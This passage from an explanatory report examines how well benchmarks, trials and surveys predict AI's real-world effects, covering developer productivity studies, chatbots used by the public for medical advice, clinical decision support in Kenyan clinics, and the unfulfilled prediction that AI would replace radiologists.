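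These checks support the result for these developers but provide little evidence about other groups. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated what repeated trials might find if the effects of AI varied as much between settings as effects do in medical and economic trials. The 95% range ran from 55% less time to 193% more, and the chance of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. For a manager at another company, the trial is therefore a reason to doubt large savings, but only weak evidence that AI would slow the company's own staff. In the pooled triage studies, too, the average was far more certain than the result at the next hospital.

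The developers' lack of practice with the tool might also explain the slowdown. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours. But Becker and colleagues found that previous Cursor users slowed down about as much as the others, and that leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. They also found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, perhaps because the tool takes a long time to master, because this developer had become slower without AI, or by chance.

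The researchers largely accept the objection that the setting was unusual. They say their developers and projects don't represent most software work, and AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also say better models might soon speed up developers in the setting they studied.

### How quickly the result aged

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and again randomized when developers could use AI. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an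 interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than the estimates. Many developers had come to rely on agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and more of them refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

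For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 27% overall. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Randomly assigning those six tasks to be done with or without AI doesn't correct this, because the other four never entered the trial.

This argument relies on the developers' own beliefs about which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial, developers badly misjudged the average effect of AI but were reasonably good at telling which tasks suited it better than others. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the bias, even if nobody can calculate its size.

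METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the organisation's new data suggest "material acceleration" from more recent models. That conclusion also depends on METR's interviews and its reasoning about the missing tasks, because the two intervals alone don't establish it. Together, this evidence makes a speedup likely but leaves its size very uncertain. A company that used the 2025 result to forecast a slowdown for 2026 would probably have been wrong, even though the trial was unusually careful.

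METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI. Because everyone does the same task, the result may not carry over to the varied work of a real project.

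### Asking people how much time they save

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they can include people who would never agree to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time on the same tasks. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question.

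These answers can differ even if everyone is accurate, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 32 hours, and the researcher spends the other eight on data dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a threefold speedup. But the analysis itself got only 1.25 times faster. If the dashboards are worth a tenth as much as the analysis, the total value of the week's work rose by 10%. In separate work on task substitution, METR distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value.

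People may also overestimate their gains. Of the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions, two had public work that METR could check, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew the first trial had found a gap of about 40 percentage points between perceived and measured effects, and corrected for it. They might also have corrected too much, or their work might benefit less from AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may well be overrepresented.

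Self-reports can also change sharply from year to year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. The tools are unlikely to have become that much worse in a year when models improved quickly. Developers may have changed what they compare their work with, or different kinds of developers may have answered.

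AI companies use such surveys to judge how much AI is speeding up their own research, which affects their estimates of risk. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

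Work records don't depend on developers' memory or self-perception. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms up to March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished pieces of work barely rose, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the submitted changes needed revision. As with the chest X-rays in LungIMPACT, speeding up one step had little effect on the final result because the next step could not keep up. The comparison assumes that the firms would have followed similar paths without the tools, which nobody can check directly.

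The effect may be larger at the companies that build AI. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, and Lorica (2026) summarises its estimates in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

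## Medical chatbots that did not help the people using them

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache can't check the answer as easily as a developer can usually check a program by running it, and may not know which symptoms to mention. Many people still ask chatbots about their health, and health services have considered using them as a first point of contact for patients. The case for this rested largely on the ability of large language models (LLMs) to pass medical licensing exams. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether that knowledge helps members of the public.

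Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a GP, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each person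 did up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
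| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds were 1.76 times higher, which implies that its members named one a little under half the time. They were also more likely to name the most serious conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose where to seek care. About 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

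Participants who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions. The developers in METR's study also kept a good opinion of a tool that had slowed them down.

### Where the answers got lost

A relevant condition could fail to reach the final answer at two points. The model might not name one, often because the person had left out something important, or the model might name one and the person might not repeat it. Roughly:

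share of people who name a relevant condition = share of conversations in which the model names one × share of those people who repeat it

Averaged over the three models, the first share was about 69%, down from 94.9% when the models read the scenarios themselves. The second was at most about 50%. (The equation is only approximate, because some people will have thought of a relevant condition that the model never mentioned.)

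Suppose a better chatbot asked such good questions that it again named a relevant condition 95% of the time. If people still repeated a relevant condition only half the time, about 48% of them would name one. The control group did about as well without a chatbot, so a developer would have to fix both problems to give people a clear benefit.

Participants had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant. This was only slightly better than the 34% or so they would have gotten by picking at random from the models' suggestions.

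To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

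The models also made mistakes. Two of them started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. One recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some users noticed that the model had misunderstood and steered it to the right answer.

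Two participants given the scenario about bleeding on the brain told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but they note that only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly. That detail, which was in the scenario, makes a dangerous cause more likely, so the model had some reason to answer them differently. It still should have asked the first person how the headache began. Meningitis was also on the doctors' list for this scenario, and lying down in a dark room is bad advice for that too.

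The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates the loss somewhat. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and did not penalise wrong guesses. This scoring favours long lists, and a chatbot answering alone may well have listed more conditions than the 1.33 that people typically named. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because people in both groups filled in the same form.

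### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tested two methods that a developer might use to predict the result, and neither worked. Unlike METR, they did not ask experts to predict it.

The first was a medical exam made up of 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from licensing exams. The team chose only questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios, and compared each model's score on a topic with the success rate of people who used that model for the matching scenario. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark. Exam scores were higher than participants' success rates at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their success rates at choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.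 The two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not have used the exam to predict which scenarios users would find hardest.

Some of that may be noise. The team found only 6 exam questions about tinnitus and 10 about bleeding on the brain, and with 10 questions one lucky guess raises the score by 10 percentage points. The exam also leaves out what caused most of the failures, because each question gives the model all the relevant facts in medical language and a few answers to choose from.

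Simulated patients did much better than real people on both measures, even though holding a conversation seems to make them a better test. The team told a second copy of GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time. The second figure is almost the same as the 56.3% that the models averaged on their own.

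The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. The table shows how much real people's success rose, on average, for each 10-point rise in simulated people's success. If the simulation matched the real differences between scenarios perfectly, this rise would be 10 points.

| Model | Choosing a course of action | Naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3 points (± 2.5) | −0.1 points (± 3.4) |
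| Llama 3 | 3.1 points (± 3.1) | −1.7 points (± 2.9) |
| Command R+ | 2.0 points (± 3.8) | −0.1 points (± 5.1) |

Each of these estimates comes from only ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship is possible in some of them, but none of the ranges comes close to 10. The simulated patients also varied far less than real people, who disagreed with one another when given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

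Other researchers have studied why simulated patients behave so differently from real ones. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that language models playing patients tend to be polite, well organised and medically coherent, and lack the emotional swings and odd phrasing of real patients. *VeriSim* (2026) is a framework for adding such communication problems to the simulation. Researchers can also train simulated users on records of real conversations, though *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) raises the possibility that the choice of records affects the conclusions about the assistant. Better simulations may eventually predict what people do, but developers would first have to check them against real people.

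### A high score without patients

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and debate possible diagnoses before settling on one. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

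This is a more demanding test than an exam because the system has to decide what to ask, which the chatbots in the Oxford trial often failed to do. Park (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without references solved 22% of them. Park also relays a criticism from TechCrunch that a real hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team, so the comparison with generalists overstates the system's advantage.

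The bigger problem for forecasters is that MAI-DxO's 83%, like the Oxford trial's 94.9%, was measured without real users. The system got answers to its questions from simulated cases, not from patients who might be frightened or forget when their pain started. If accuracy fell by the same proportion with real users as it did in the Oxford trial, 83% would become about 30%. A doctor using the system would probably do better than a member of the public, but a hospital cannot tell from the benchmark where between 30% and 83% its own result would fall. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

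### Newer models

All three chatbots in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. No one has yet repeated the trial with the best models of 2026, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested how newer models respond to a vague first message. They wrote four scripts in which a patient first describes something that sounds harmless and reveals the danger later. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions skipped insulin and strange breathing, which are signs of a life-threatening complication of diabetes. They ran each script once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were current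 in July 2026.

In 9 of the 12 runs, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models started by asking about chronic illness or regular medication. A patient who stopped reading after the advice about bland food could have gone to bed with a medical emergency. The models were more careful when the first message was "chest hurt", which sounds alarming by itself.

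A short instruction to ask questions first cut the number of runs with premature advice from 9 to 0. It was less successful at getting the models to ask the right questions, as only one of the three asked about chronic illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. The study is a small demonstration with scripted patients, and advice before questions isn't always harmful, but the results suggest that one cause of the Oxford result remained after two years of progress.

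Newer models aren't always better at judging urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested models on 112 psychiatric cases, with no human user involved. In one version of the test, GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency 42.0% of the time, GPT-5 45.5% and the newer GPT-5.4 42.9%. These differences could easily be due to chance. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the design of such tests causes some of the failures they find, so these percentages may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

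Chatbots that interview the user seem to reduce the first of the two losses. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study in which 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked these lists against diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician. On average, the interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate. Their lists of five contained the right diagnosis in 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the style of interview.

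Those figures look much better than the Oxford trial's 34.5%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list. The closest equivalent in the Oxford trial is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the model named a relevant condition. The Google study did not test whether people picked the right diagnosis from the list or went to the right place for help. It did find that real users gave the chatbot too little information unless it asked. This answers a reasonable objection to the Oxford trial, that its participants were healthy people acting out a text, whereas someone with real stomach pain can say exactly where it hurts and may answer more carefully.

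In other studies, patients seem to have benefited. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on a tool built specifically to assess symptoms. Patients were less uncertain after using it and made more appropriate use of health services. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of a structured one that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Researchers offered the chatbots to 5,960 American adults. Those who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and to know what they wanted to ask. That is a modest and probably achievable goal, though the study relied on people's own reports of feeling prepared.

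### The same model in Kenyan clinics

Users with medical training can get more out of a model, but they don't always. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students worked on written cases. Those with a language model found the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. But Bean and colleagues cite a study in which a model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses and did better alone than the doctors did with its help.

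*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a model during real appointments. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o, one of the models that had failed to help people in the Oxford trial. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care at such clinics. The tool reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may overrule. Clinicians don't have to decide what to ask the model, and they have the training to judge its advice.

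From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to those who did not. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly higher total of 39,849 visits.) Independent doctors reviewed a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

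Penda did not get this result right away. In the first version of the tool, in 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The 2025 version ran automatically, but in its first month clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer serious problems uncorrected than those without it. Penda could measure this because the tool also ran for the second group without showing them its advice. Managers checked the red warnings and found that most were good, so the model's accuracy wasn't the problem. As in the Oxford trial, people were shown correct advice and did not use it.

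Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool and coach clinicians in using it, tracked how often each clinician left a red warning unresolved, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. Some had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, which was too late for the advice to help, and had to change how they worked. The tool's effect grew after this campaign began. A forecast based on the quality of the warnings would have overestimated the effect in the first month, and extrapolating from that month would have underestimated it in the following weeks.

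Testing before the launch also failed to reveal that the tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so its responses arrived too late to be useful. Penda discovered this only by watching clinicians at work, and rewrote the software until the average response took less than three seconds. It had also chosen GPT-4o for its speed, over slower reasoning models that do better on hard medical questions. Someone comparing benchmark scores would have recommended one of the slower models, which clinicians might have ignored.

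OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewing doctors saw only the written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The largest drop, 32%, was in errors in taking the patient's history, which better notes would affect most. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Because so few patients in either group were still unwell, the study would have had difficulty detecting a benefit to their health.

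## Radiologists, who were expected to be replaced

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton thought it was "just completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

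Hinton also allowed for a longer wait, but accounts differ on whether he capped it at ten years. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the range as five years "or 10 at most". A forum post that slightly paraphrases the speech, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, has "it might be ten years". The ten years ended in late 2026.

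The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was qualified to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, regulators and patients would behave, which was outside his expertise.

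Hinton has since narrowed the claim. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most medical images together. His clarification of the prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify his advice, which was about jobs.

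### What happened to the jobs

American hospitals offered a record 1,208 residency places (training posts for new doctors) in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The article also reports that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 that year, over 48% more than in 2015, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a higher average for 2025 of $571,000, up 9% from a year earlier.

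In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings for radiologists, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota grew much faster, by 55% after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

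Radiologists did adopt AI during this time. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 devices that use AI, and Knowable Magazine reports that three quarters of them were for radiology. Roughly half of American radiologists now use AI in some way, according to Seth's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. Many of them get only modest help from it. Works in Progress cites a 2025 survey in which only 19% of respondents who had started to pilot or use AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

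Hospitals would probably have needed more radiologists even without AI, because Americans have got older and more of them have health insurance. Rising pay and unfilled posts are mostly signs that demand grew faster than the supply of trained people. Stopping training in 2016 would have made that shortage much worse, since a radiology residency often takes five or six years.

Hinton's advice was sound only if several things were going to happen within a few years:

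- AI had to read most kinds of scan better than radiologists, including at hospitals that had no part in building it.
- Regulators, insurers and those who pay for care had to let hospitals use it without a radiologist.
- Reading scans had to be most of a radiologist's work.
- The number of scans had to grow too slowly to use up the time that AI saved.

### Accuracy at another hospital

AI soon began to beat radiologists on benchmarks. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, which was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases.

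Developers often test a model on scans from very few places. Among the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. This problem, called distribution shift, can arise from slight differences in scanners or record-keeping. Developers also tend to leave blurred, dark or ambiguous images out of the training data, so models get the least training on the scans where doctors most need help. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding because both look bright.

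A newer example comes from Britain's National Health Service. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers first ran Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old mammograms. It caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist who had read them. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later. They then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to reset its threshold because of a distribution shift. Such a system scores each image and flags those above the threshold, so if images from a new scanner get slightly higher scores, the old threshold will flag too many healthy women. Resetting the threshold is simple once someone notices the problem.

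Most radiology models have also been limited to one task on one type of image, such as detecting lung nodules on chest CTs. About 60% of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but those conditions account for a minority of scans in American hospitals. A radiologist would need dozens of models to cover a day's work.

This limit may not last. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a tool that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that the FDA has also given "breakthrough" status, which it reserves for promising devices, to software that drafts whole reports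 on chest X-rays. The status isn't an approval, but a hospital planning for 2030 can't be sure it will still need a separate model for every finding.

### Software that did well in trials and badly in clinics

Radiologists had already been disappointed once by software that read mammograms. In the 1990s companies developed computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. In trials, radiologists who used the software were more accurate than those who didn't. The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, helped pay for it. Radiologists got $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with the software, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of mammograms.

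Researchers then studied about 430,000 mammograms from 43 ordinary clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted the software during that time. Biopsies at those seven rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

That study could have missed a small benefit, because only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with the software. Larger studies make a missed benefit less likely. One covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, and NEJM Clinician reports that clinics that adopted the software called back slightly more women (8.9%, up from 8.4%) and were no better at catching cancers. Another, of more than 625,000 digital mammograms, found no improvement on any measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided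 detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018, two decades after its approval.

One likely reason is that radiologists relied too much on the software's marks. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast screening specialists read a set of mammograms with the marks, and a different group read the same films without them. Those with the marks found barely half of the cancers, while the others found 68%. The gap was widest on films where the software had missed the cancer, as if the specialists had taken the lack of marks to mean there was no cancer. People with a tool also did worse than people without it in the Oxford trial.

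The early trials could not have revealed this if radiologists behaved differently when they knew researchers were testing them. In a study of 27 mammogram readers, accuracy on a standard test set had practically no correlation with accuracy on real patients. If a test can't predict how well radiologists do at work, it probably can't predict how well they will do there with new software.

### A screening trial that succeeded

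A forecast based only on the record of computer-aided detection would have been too pessimistic about the AI that followed it. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas, much as the older software had.

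In the trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, or about 29% more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports this along with a 44% drop in the number of readings radiologists had to do. If nearly all of that drop came from skipping the second reading, about 88% of the mammograms must have been read only once.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next.

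| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more, and it succeeded. It estimated a 12% fall, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reprints the journal's press release, presents the 12% fall as a finding, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

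Screening caught 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Chance aside, most of the extra cancers would not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so nobody can yet tell how much of the 29% increase in detection helped the women.

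It is still a strong result, and the design probably explains part of it. The older software only added marks to mammograms, whereas the Swedish system also decided which ones needed a second radiologist. Its developers built and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, which should have made it less sensitive to distribution shift. The saving depends on the setting, though, because an American clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to drop. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so Gommers says that the trial does not support replacing radiologists.

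### Who may sign the report

A hospital can do without the radiologist only if the law allows it and someone accepts the risk. The FDA requires the maker of software that assists a doctor to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. The maker of software that works alone must also show that it will reject any scan it can't handle, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

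IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few systems the FDA has cleared to work alone. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it needs two sharp photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. These limits make the system safer and leave plenty of work for people.

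Insurers are also cautious, because diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts in the United States and one faulty program can injure many patients. Works in Progress reports that standard contracts now often cover only scans that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". IDx-DR's maker addresses this by promising to pay for damage caused by its product's errors. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a physician does the final reading, so a hospital that let AI work alone would lose that income.

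Doctors in 2016 already needed licences and malpractice cover, so a forecaster could have foreseen that software would raise similar questions about licensing and liability, though not the wording of these contracts. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Pennsylvania Gazette for its article *Premature Autopsy* that the people predicting radiologists' replacement understood computer vision but not radiology.

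### Automating a task and replacing a job

Besides interpreting images, radiologists decide which scans to do and how, supervise them, discuss results with other doctors, and teach. In a 2012 study at three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. This is the main evidence that AI could take over that task without replacing radiologists.

A reader of Works in Progress objected to it in a comment. Talking to colleagues took up only 17.8% of the time in the study, and most of the rest was teaching and interventional radiology, in which doctors use live images to guide procedures inside the body. Many radiologists do neither. The study also counted meals. If a radiologist only reads scans and talks to colleagues, in the same proportions as in the study, reading takes up 36.4/(36.4 + 17.8), or about 67%, of the job. The objection is a good one, because most people who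 talk about replacing radiologists have this kind of radiologist in mind.

The two figures lead to very different forecasts. Let r be the share of working time that goes on reading, a the share of reading time that AI saves, and V the number of scans relative to today. If the other work grows in step with the number of scans, then:

radiologists needed, relative to today = V × (1 − r × a)

| Reading as a share of the job | Reading time AI saves | Radiologists needed for today's scans | Growth in scans that would keep them all employed |
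|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | half | 82% | 22% |
| 36% | all | 64% | 56% |
| 67% | half | 67% | 50% |
| 67% | all | 33% | 203% |

So far the time savings have been smaller than any of these. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of the company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports. An hour is 10% of a ten-hour shift, and an 11% increase in scans would use up the time saved. American radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

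Gans and his co-authors made a less dramatic but better forecast than Hinton's in their book *Prediction Machines*, written after his speech. They went through radiologists' tasks and identified five roles that would remain for people, at least for some years, such as choosing the image and overruling the machine. They did not conclude that radiologists' jobs were safe, because other specialists might take over those roles, or hospitals might create a new job that combined radiology with the analysis of biopsies.

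### Cheaper scans, and more of them

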